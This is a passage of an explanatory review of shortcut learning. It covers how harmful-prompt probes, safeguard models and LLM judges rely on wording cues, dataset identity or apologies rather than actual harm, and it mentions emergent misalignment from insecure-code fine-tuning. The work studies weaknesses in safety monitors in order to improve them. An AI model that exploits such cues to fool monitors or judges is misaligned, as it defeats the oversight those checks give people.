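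The researchers built a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which could classify every case on its own. After training several kinds of networks, they shuffled a feature's values between cases to destroy its connection with the label. Performance dropped to chance when they shuffled the linear feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the others at once. The networks could learn the more complex five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when the researchers removed the linear one.

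The result also held for images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone.

In a further experiment, the simple feature could classify only 95% of cases correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. Networks trained on both kinds of feature still used only the simple one and scored about 95% on new cases. A search over four training settings did not help. In the team's other tests, combining several networks did not help either, because each network ignored the complex features. If simplicity bias is at work in the running example, averaging five probes trained on the same requests could leave the company with the same shortcut.

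It is uncertain how far this applies to real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They define a feature for networks with one hidden layer and establish the bias in those networks. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the cues in real data are simple. This is plausible for the opening words, because recognising three fixed words at the start of a request takes much less computation than working out what someone could do with the answer.

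### Predictive features and available ones

A feature can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability). They generated data in which they could set the two separately. In each case, an intended feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and a second feature was no more reliable. They could make the second feature more available by amplifying it, so that it accounted for more of the variation in the input.

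Both features carry some information, so a sensible rule might use both. The researchers therefore calculated the statistically best rule and measured how much more the network relied on the second feature than that rule did. When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When one feature was sufficiently more available, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, the second feature was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the intended one. The excess reliance in these experiments grew as the researchers added layers to the network.

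Their mathematical account gives the trade-off a compact form. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, before amplification. A larger μ means a more predictive feature. For a network with one layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear building block, their approximation makes the network more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

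a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Their formula gives a predictivity μ of about 1.04 for a feature that is right 85% of the time and about 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. Taken literally, the inequality means that the weaker feature wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times the stronger feature's. The derivation assumes that the cases in each class are tightly clustered, so this exact threshold isn't reliable for real data. The useful result is that availability multiplies predictivity, so a large enough advantage in one can make up for a deficit in the other.

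The same team found a similar effect in pictures. They trained an image network on scenes containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too much, even if the square predicted the class more reliably. Backgrounds may become shortcuts so often because they usually fill more of a picture than the object does. In the landbird and waterbird pictures, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in the wrong setting.

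*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue becomes more available, by the paper's own measure, as its correlation with the label rises, so availability and correlation may be hard to separate in practice. The measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another one. If the company found that its probe had learned the opening words early in training, the probe might still have learned a second cue afterwards.

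Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias in linear models, which is only partly reassuring for the linear probe in the running example. The probe's inputs are the activations of a deep nonlinear chatbot, whose training has already determined which features are easy to read off. A linear probe is also limited to features that a weighted sum of activations can express. If the chosen layer represents the opening words that way but represents harm nonlinearly, the opening words may be the best feature the probe can use.

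### Do larger language models behave the same way?

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards, but there is some direct evidence that shortcuts persist in larger language models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current models rely on correlations between a text's grammatical form and its subject area. The results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are speculative because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the relevant dataset. They also did not test reasoning models.

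*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to the paper, the code examples carry a broader feature along with the intended task, and the model learns that feature as a shortcut. The paper's method for blocking the feature removed all the misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter model in the team's tests. This result supports the explanation, but the method could work even if the explanation is incomplete.

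The seed also matters for reward models, which developers use as a proxy for people's judgment. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those differences may not matter, since several of the 16 answers could be about equally good.

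More recently, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. Accuracy varied more between these runs than under any change the team made to the data or training method. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, yet all three models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended. Evidently, a training set can make one behaviour consistent across seeds while another varies widely. Unlike in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary accuracy scores differed too.

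Scale and pretraining do help. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test in the table above, including those neither had trained for. But its results still depended on the seed, and on pictures with altered contrast its copies varied more than ResNet-50's. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models trained from different seeds. After an early period of divergence, the larger models grew more alike again, while the smaller ones never did.

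Separate training runs can agree because they all learned the intended rule or because they all learned the same shortcut, as the networks of Shah and colleagues did. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found similar agreement when it gave coding models programming tasks with details missing. On one benchmark, for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved indistinguishably, so comparing them would not have revealed that the task had several readings. Similarly, if a company trains ten probes and they always agree, this does not show that its data single out harm.

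Making equally accurate models agree would not help either. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents methods that reduce disagreement among such models while keeping their accuracy competitive. Two of the methods detect and correct biases in particular regions of the data, and one of these explicitly uses a separate validation set. If the company's validation requests come from the same collection and chat logs as the rest, the models will make no errors on them that would reveal reliance on the opening words.

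### Where proxies pick up their cues

Safety datasets often make shortcuts more available than necessary because their harmful and harmless examples come from different sources. Each source has its own typical length, vocabulary, punctuation and subject matter, and these features can together identify the source even if each is imperfect. Suppose nine such features each identify the right source 80% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote among them is right 98% of the time. If the company finds and removes two of them, a vote among the other seven is still right 97% of the time. A probe can therefore keep most of its accuracy after its designers have removed the cues they noticed.

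A proxy can still learn a shortcut when the same model generates both kinds of example. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on pairs of good and bad answers, warns that a language model asked for both answers in a single request may write them as a deliberate contrast, with differences in style that a reward model could learn instead of the content.

Selection can favour a shortcut even when none of the candidates has been trained on the verdicts. Suppose a company has only ten past verdicts, each from a long investigation, and looks through 1,000 cheap measurements for one that matches them all. If every measurement were worthless and matched each verdict with a probability of one half, a given one would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 has a perfect record is

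1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62

provided that the measurements are independent. Someone who sees only the winner, and doesn't know about the 999 others, would find its record impressive. Fresh verdicts would quickly expose a lucky match, because the winner would be right on only about half of them. They wouldn't expose a measurement that relies on a cue, as long as the new cases came from the same source.

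Selecting among trained models by validation score may also fail to exclude shortcuts. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT. The top 15% of runs on one set of examples were only 0.09% better than average on a second set from the same benchmark. The validation score was more informative for the larger BERT, whose runs differed much more in underlying quality. When candidates are nearly tied, picking the highest score is almost a random choice, and the candidates may include both models that use a shortcut and models that learned the intended rule.

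Someone who writes a proxy by hand, such as a list of suspicious phrases, does something similar to this training. An employee who reads the 300 harmful requests in the running example would soon notice "Give instructions for" and might add it to the list. If the employee then tests the list on the same 600 requests and revises it until no errors remain, the list will fit those requests for the same reasons a trained probe would. It will also reflect the employee's idea of what harmful requests look like, which comes from cases that somebody has already caught. One advantage of a written list is that a colleague can read it and ask why those three words should indicate harm.

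### What a better rule costs

If the intended rule fits the data as well as the shortcut does, steering training towards the intended rule should not reduce the ordinary score. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture this for underspecified problems, with some preliminary support. In the kidney study, a version trained without the time stamps predicted as well on ordinary records as one trained with them.

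They found something similar when they fine-tuned BERT 100 times to rate how alike two sentences are. They measured how closely each copy's associations between professions and gender followed American employment statistics. That correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The copies' agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 and was only weakly related to the gender correlation, so a copy could evidently do the task well without relying heavily on gender.

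Later results are mixed. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, fine-tuned models of about three billion parameters on two reasoning tasks. Their method splits a prediction into two steps to reduce the influence of misleading associations from pretraining. With only 100 training examples, it could outperform ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. The remedy for emergent misalignment described above, however, lost 2% of the improvement that fine-tuning had produced on the coding task.

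*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a clearer loss of performance. The researchers collected 124 misleading patterns in questions about real images and tested 15 models that handle both pictures and text. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped models with patterns they had not seen before, but reduced their overall performance. One explanation is that the models depend on shortcuts so heavily that they do worse without them. Another is that many of these cues are informative about ordinary pictures, so a model that ignores them has less information to use. The conjecture covers only cases where the intended features are informative enough on their own, so it doesn't predict that these models could improve on misleading patterns without losing overall performance.

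The company could run a small version of the kidney experiment by deleting the opening words from every training request before the chatbot processes it, then training a new probe. If the new probe still matched the panel on the 600 requests, with their opening words also deleted, the old probe could have got its perfect score without those words. The new probe might still be relying on other features typical of the collection, such as request length or vocabulary.

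## Do detectors of harmful prompts rely on shortcuts?

Researchers have run similar experiments on real detectors of harmful prompts, and many responded strongly to wording. The evidence is clearest for simple probes trained on two public datasets. It is less clear how much of their poor performance on new data comes from relying on wording. At least one detector must be using more than keywords.

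### From familiar datasets to new ones

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven chatbots from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe classified a prompt as harmful or harmless from the activations of the prompt's last token. For the ordinary test, the team combined one dataset of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts and set aside a fifth of the total. The probes classified more than 98% of these correctly.

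The team then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The probes classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly as harmless, but detected only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

These figures depend partly on the threshold. If a probe gives lower scores to all unfamiliar prompts, it can miss every prompt in HarmBench and still score those prompts higher than the ones in Dolly. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy rather than AUC, so their results don't show how well the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

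Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured both. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, although the results are mostly unflattering to the probes he built. He collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material, such as an email, that a model processes for its user).

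Standard cross-validation mixes all the datasets and sets aside a fifth of the prompts at a time, so nearly every test prompt closely resembles some of the training prompts. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. He merged two very similar datasets, which left 17, then held out each one in turn and calculated one AUC from the pooled scores.

| Chatbot | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets | Reported gap, in points |
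|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row actually give a gap of 16.9 points. For Llama, the drop in AUC means a random malicious prompt ranks below a random harmless one about once in 11 comparisons instead of once in 250.

Some of the gap may come from combining the scores. A different probe scores each unseen dataset, so a malicious prompt may rank too low just because its probe gives low scores in general. The best threshold varied widely, from 0.01 for two datasets to 0.73 for another. But this can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy also fell within a single dataset. On jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1% when it had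 not. Choosing the best threshold for that dataset would hardly have raised the lower figure.

Holding out one dataset at a time can still overstate a probe's performance if a closely related dataset stays in the training data. Fomin's probes detected 71.1% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when he held out each dataset separately, but 44.6% when he held out both together.

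*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) found a similar loss with nine chatbots and seven prompt-safety benchmarks. The best single-layer probe had an average AUC of 0.941 on familiar benchmarks and 0.842 on unseen ones. Methods that combined evidence from many layers did better on unseen benchmarks, with AUCs of about 0.90.

We would expect a fall of this kind from a probe that relies on cues, but it could also happen because the new dataset contains kinds of harm that the training data lacked, or much longer prompts. To find out whether wording is responsible, researchers have to change the wording and the harm separately.

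### What counting words can show

Wang and colleagues first trained a Naive Bayes classifier for comparison. It estimates how much more often each word or short run of words occurs in harmful prompts than in harmless ones and multiplies these ratios together, using no other information about what a prompt means. On the ordinary test, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

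A method that only counts words could nearly pass the test, so a shortcut was available, but the probes may not have used it. A panel of experts would also agree with the word counter on most of these prompts without counting words themselves.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, studied safeguard models, which are separate language models trained to classify prompts. They looked for likely cues in the training data of one of them, WildGuard, by calculating the local mutual information between each word w and each label y:

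LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is positive when the label is more common among prompts containing the word than among all prompts. Multiplying by p(w, y), how often the word and the label occur together, keeps rare words from dominating the list. The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Much of the training data is synthetic, and its safe prompts tend to be phrased as questions and its harmful ones as commands. The opening words in the running example are a cruder version of the same pattern.

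To see whether such words affected the output, the team made unordered lists of up to 100 of the words most associated with harm. The lists didn't ask for anything, so the researchers counted them as safe. WildGuard and another safeguard model, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of these lists as the number of words grew. Rejections did not rise in this way for lists of random words.

The words alone can therefore make these models more likely to reject a prompt. The comparison with Naive Bayes could not establish the same for the probes. However, a list of alarming words is unlike an ordinary prompt, and a cautious person might flag it too, so the test doesn't reliably show how much weight the models give the same words in a complete sentence.

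### Removing the harm but keeping the form

In a more direct test of their probes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They tested the probes on these cleaned prompts, then had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts to remove the instructional phrasing and tested the probes again.

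The paper reports accuracies of 8% to 37% on the cleaned prompts and 83% to 100% on the paraphrased ones. But it never defines accuracy for prompts that have changed from harmful to harmless, and its explanations conflict. At one point it predicts that a probe that detected actual harm would do much worse on the cleaned prompts, which makes sense only if "harmful" is still scored as the correct answer. In that case, an accuracy of 8% would mean that the probe had rightly classified 92% of them as harmless.

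Later, the paper attributes the higher accuracy after paraphrasing to the probes correctly identifying the prompts as benign. The correct answer must then be "harmless", and only this reading supports the paper's conclusion. An accuracy of 8% on cleaned prompts is therefore a false alarm rate of 92%, and the table converts the results for probes trained with Alpaca the same way.

| Chatbot | Source of prompts | Accuracy on original prompts | False alarms, cleaned | False alarms, cleaned and paraphrased |
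|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

A probe that responded only to harm would have classified the cleaned prompts as harmless, and so would one that required both harm and the typical form, so the results count against both. They fit a probe that responds only to the form or one that responds to either form or harm. To tell these two apart, the team would have had to paraphrase the original harmful prompts and check whether the probes still caught them. The misses on unfamiliar datasets suggest that harm alone often did not trigger the probes, but those probes were trained on different data.

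The edits may also have changed more than the prompts' harmfulness. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A probe might react to such odd phrases, or to a word that resembles a suspicious one. Paraphrasing probably removed some of these oddities along with the instructional form, so we can't attribute the whole recovery to the change of form.

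The result didn't depend much on the type of probe. On Gemma-3-4b, three kinds of classifier, including a small neural network, were all about 23% to 30% accurate on cleaned prompts. In the test on unfamiliar datasets, probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly.

Vocabulary had a separate effect. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain this, because the prompts in Dolly were also new to the probes tested on them, and those probes flagged only 5% to 21%.

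*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in streaming probes, which monitor a text as the model processes it. These probes often flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive biological terms. The paper proposes requiring evidence from several parts of a text before the probe raises an alarm, so that a single technical term is less likely to trigger it.

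### A ranking that turned upside down

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a more severe failure. Removing highly predictive words from the prompts lowered its probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUC of 0.10 means that the probes rank a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one 90% of the time. Probes that had lost all their information would have scored about 0.5, whereas reversing these probes' scores would give an AUC of 0.90. So the altered prompts still differed in some systematic way that affected the scores, but in the wrong direction.

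Removing words can create such a difference. Suppose a probe only counts suspicious words, and harmful prompts contain five of them on average while harmless prompts contain one. The researchers list the words that best predict harm and delete them from every prompt. The harmful prompts may lose all five while the harmless prompts keep theirs, because a word that also appears in harmless prompts is less predictive and might not make the list. The probe would then give the harmless prompts higher scores.

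A reversed ranking is therefore compatible with a probe that counts keywords. But deleting the words that name a weapon or a crime may also remove the harm. If the prompts keep their original labels, even a perfect probe will score worse, because it will pass prompts that have become harmless but are still labelled harmful. The collapse shows that the deleted words, or something that disappeared with them, had a large effect on the scores, but its size doesn't measure how far the probe relied on vocabulary instead of intent.

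The same paper tests probes on harmful and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. This comparison is easier to interpret because counting words can't separate the prompts, and the correct answer doesn't depend on whether an edit has left the harm intact. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on this test, but in a pilot study, probes trained on such pairs did substantially better.

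### Looking for cues in the weights

Researchers can also examine a probe's internals for signs that it depends on particular datasets. Raw activations are hard to use for this because each number tends to reflect several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns a token's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each number in the new list, called a feature, corresponds to a single recognisable concept.

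Fomin trained a classifier on such features and recorded the weight wⱼ that it gave each feature j. He then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out one dataset i each time, and recorded the new weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. A feature's retention is the smallest share of its weight that survives any of these omissions:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier and 0.06 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.03. Fomin found a feature that kept only 3% of its weight when he left out the jayavibhav dataset. Comparing how often features are active in the two classes would not have exposed this dependence, because the feature was active more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones.

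Fomin flagged features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 22 (44%) of the 50 for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off; for Llama, the share was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

An unstable weight doesn't prove that a feature is a cue. If two features usually occur together, the classifier can divide the weight between them in different ways, and leaving out a dataset may change the division even if both features are genuine signs of harm. A genuine sign of harm may also occur mainly in one dataset. For example, the Mosscap dataset consists of attempts to extract a password, and a feature that responds to such attempts could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out. Conversely, a cue that occurs in every dataset could have a stable weight.

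To test for a causal effect, Fomin removed all 14 features flagged for Llama. The average AUC on datasets with both kinds of prompt changed only from 0.867 to 0.866, so he doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between familiar and unseen datasets. The detector may have relied on other features instead, as in the earlier example, where a vote among nine cues was almost as accurate after two were removed.

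He also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In each of 11 of the 17 datasets used for the main test, all the prompts had the same label, so a probe could label them correctly by recognising the dataset. Like the Naive Bayes result, this is evidence that a shortcut is available. We would expect a good representation to distinguish password attacks from ordinary business emails, whether or not a detector uses the difference.

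### Remedies that hardly helped

If probes fail because they recognise datasets, making the datasets harder to recognise should help. Fomin tried this in several ways. One trained a network to detect malicious prompts while penalising it for retaining information about each prompt's source. Another removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. He also changed how much different datasets, attack types and labels counted in training, and set the flagged features to zero for Gemma. The seven remedies changed overall performance on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

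Removing the 16 directions had the worst overall effect, but the results varied widely between datasets. Detection improved by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points. Fomin concludes that the activations encode dataset identity and harm in partly overlapping directions, so removing one damages the other. He did not try every setting of these methods, so a better version might still work.

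Tasawong and colleagues tried to correct WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and had the model score the shuffled version. They then subtracted part of this score from the original prompt's score. How much they subtracted depended on the prompt's share of keywords and on a strength α that they chose.

With the full correction for words associated with harm, precision (the share of flagged prompts that were really harmful) rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall (the share of harmful prompts that were flagged) fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with safety lowered precision and raised recall. Changing the threshold usually makes a similar trade, and the largest gain on a measure that combines precision and recall was only 1.2 points. Subtracting the influence of keywords evidently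 doesn't make the model better at interpreting the rest of the prompt.

### Evidence of more than shortcuts

The probe's AUC drops substantially on unseen datasets, from 0.996 to 0.912, but remains far above chance. A probe that had learned only the peculiarities of its training datasets should have done much worse. Some of this success could still come from cues that many datasets share, such as commands in harmful prompts and questions in harmless ones.

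The probe also compares well with some dedicated safeguards. Fomin set its threshold to match the 3.0% false alarm rate of LlamaGuard, a safeguard model from Meta. On datasets it was not trained on, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect prompt injections, while LlamaGuard caught 27.4%. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, which its developers had trained it to detect, compared with 63.9% for the probe. Replacing a probe because it loses accuracy on new data may therefore not improve detection.

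Tasawong and colleagues' own figures contain evidence that WildGuard does more than match keywords. In XSTest, words associated with safety make up 29.4% of the average harmless prompt and 36.2% of the average harmful one. Words associated with harm make up about 13% of each. A rule based on these proportions would, if anything, let through more of the harmful prompts than the harmless ones. Yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts, and 98.4% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

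WildGuard did much worse on ORBench than on XSTest: only 39.9% of the ORBench prompts it flagged were harmful. ORBench's harmless prompts are closer in vocabulary to the harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data, which fits the idea that keywords mislead it. But all six safeguard models in the study found the benchmark difficult, and the best reached a precision of only 72.5%. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, so the difference between ORBench and XSTest doesn't isolate the effect of keywords.

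A probe's failures may also be poor evidence of what the chatbot it reads can do. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the chatbots directly whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The chatbots could evidently distinguish harmful from harmless prompts that the probes confused. This comparison used the original prompts, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots would have avoided the false alarms on the cleaned ones.

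How a probe learns its weights may affect whether it relies on shortcuts. Sim and Park compared fitted probes, which are trained to separate the classes as well as possible, with probes that use only the average activations of each class. On familiar benchmarks, one of the averaging probes had an AUC of 0.911, below the 0.941 of the best single-layer fitted probe. On unseen benchmarks, the averaging probe did better, with 0.889 compared with 0.842. This may be because fitting exploits small differences peculiar to the training data, which have less influence on the averages.

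Neither approach solved the problem on the three hardest unseen benchmarks. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best method based on distances to the class averages caught only 37.5% of harmful prompts. Its AUC on these benchmarks was 0.837, so someone looking only at AUC would have had little reason to expect it to miss so many prompts at that threshold.

Google DeepMind's work on production probes provides the best evidence that a probe can keep much of its accuracy when its inputs change in realistic ways. Kramár and colleagues tested only for requests about cyberattacks, but every test set differed in some way from the training and validation data. For example, the probes trained on harmless traffic from one Google product and were tested on traffic from another. Their training data also included hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, so a probe could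 not do well in training just by flagging security vocabulary.

The team's selected probe takes a weighted average of the token scores in each overlapping ten-token window, and its final score is the highest of these averages. Although trained only on short prompts, it missed just 3.03% of attacks inside very long ones. The simple averaging probe missed nearly all of them, and a probe that took a weighted average over the whole prompt missed 87.88%. The selected probe raised false alarms on only 1.23% of long harmless prompts.

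The probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The team could reduce the error further by using Flash to classify the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, though the margins of error were wide. The overall error gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking harmless users. It can therefore be low even when a probe misses many attacks. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten to test the detectors.

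The improvement on long prompts came from a better way of combining token scores, so it doesn't show that the probe had stopped using cues. Results on the hard negatives are better evidence of whether it had. The selected probe raised false alarms on 6.71% of the short hard negatives, well below the rates given earlier for the averaging probe and Flash. But harmless short prompts that looked like attacks were still almost ten times as likely to trigger it as ordinary ones, which had a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

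## Do automated judges and cheap benchmarks agree with costlier verdicts for the wrong reasons?

Like probes, other cheap measurements stand in for costlier ones. A language model can judge a chatbot's answers in place of a panel, a handful of questions can stand in for a full benchmark, and a written biology test can stand in for a laboratory trial. Researchers have found large gaps between some of these proxies and their targets, but a gap alone doesn't show that a proxy uses a shortcut. The proxy and the target may measure different things, or the costlier measurement may be too imprecise to establish a gap. To show a shortcut, researchers have to change the suspected cue while keeping the target property the same, or know how the proxy arrives at its output.

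### Judges that favour an apology

Suppose the company wants to know which of two versions of its chatbot gives safer answers. It could show pairs of answers to another language model and ask which is safer. Researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge and usually check it by measuring how often the judge agrees with human annotators. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) warn in *Safer or Luckier?* that a judge can agree for the wrong reasons. Suppose annotators labelled one answer in each pair safe and the other unsafe, and 80% of the safe answers contain an apology but none of the unsafe ones do. A judge that picked the apologetic answer, and guessed when there was none, would agree with the annotators on 90% of pairs, so high agreement can't show whether the judge recognises safety or only apologies.

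The researchers therefore altered answers in ways they considered irrelevant to safety. In one test, they left the answer in place but put an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond in front of it. In others, they added a fake source, added a closing offer of further help, reworded the answer at greater length, or swapped the order of the two answers. They tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of answers covering misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of unsafe content.

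In their first test, the judge compared each answer with an altered copy of itself and could declare a tie, which was the correct response. The researchers calculated the share of pairs in which the judge chose the altered copy minus the share in which it chose the original. In the second test, which is closer to ordinary use, the judge compared answers from two different models. The researchers altered all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The table gives the results for seven judges in percentage points. A positive number means that the judge favoured the apology or the answer it saw first.

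| Judge | Apology, answer against its copy | Apology, two models | Position, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The first column shows how consistently a judge favours apologies, but not how much weight it gives them. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny weight can decide every pair. The second column is a better guide to the practical effect, which is smaller but still matters. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a model could gain 15 points over a competitor by apologising before giving the same answers. Random variation doesn't explain this gain. Repeating a run changed 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's individual votes but moved the win rates by less than one point.

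This is direct evidence that most of these judges respond to a cue, but it doesn't show how much of their agreement with people depends on it. To find out, someone could remove the apologies from the human-labelled answers and measure agreement again. The judges' agreement with people was also only 62% to 71%. All of the judges were models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may not favour apologies to the same degree.

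A preference for the first answer is a serious error, but it can't produce agreement with people if the safer answer is equally likely to come first or second. In the two-model test, no judge clearly favoured answers with a fake source, and several marked them down by up to 8 points. That could be good judgement, since a false citation may make misinformation more convincing. Longer rewordings had little effect in that test, with shifts below 2.5 points.

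Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more robust to these alterations. Larger models usually agreed with the annotators more than smaller models from the same family did, but they were not consistently more robust. The researchers singled out Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet for their high agreement, yet both often chose the copy with the apology, so choosing a judge by its agreement score would not have excluded this fault.

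### What a jury can cancel out

As a remedy, the researchers tried juries of several judges that decide by majority vote. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose Command R Plus for its robustness and the other two partly because they had opposite position biases. This jury was much less sensitive to the alterations than individual judges typically were, and all the juries they tried agreed with people about as well as the best single judges or better.

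The best jury still responded to apologies and position, and the table suggests why. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet have opposite position biases, but when their votes cancel out, Command R Plus decides, and it favours the first answer. On apologies, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet lean the same way, so they can outvote Command R Plus. Like averaging several probes, voting can't remove a bias that most members share. To choose members whose biases offset one another, the company also has to know which biases to test for.

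Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of asking which answer is safer. They did not test whether this reduces the effect of apologies.

### The same answers in another style

A judge can also change its verdict when an answer's presentation changes but the human verdict doesn't. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four judges that label a single answer as harmful or safe. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99% of the time in each style.

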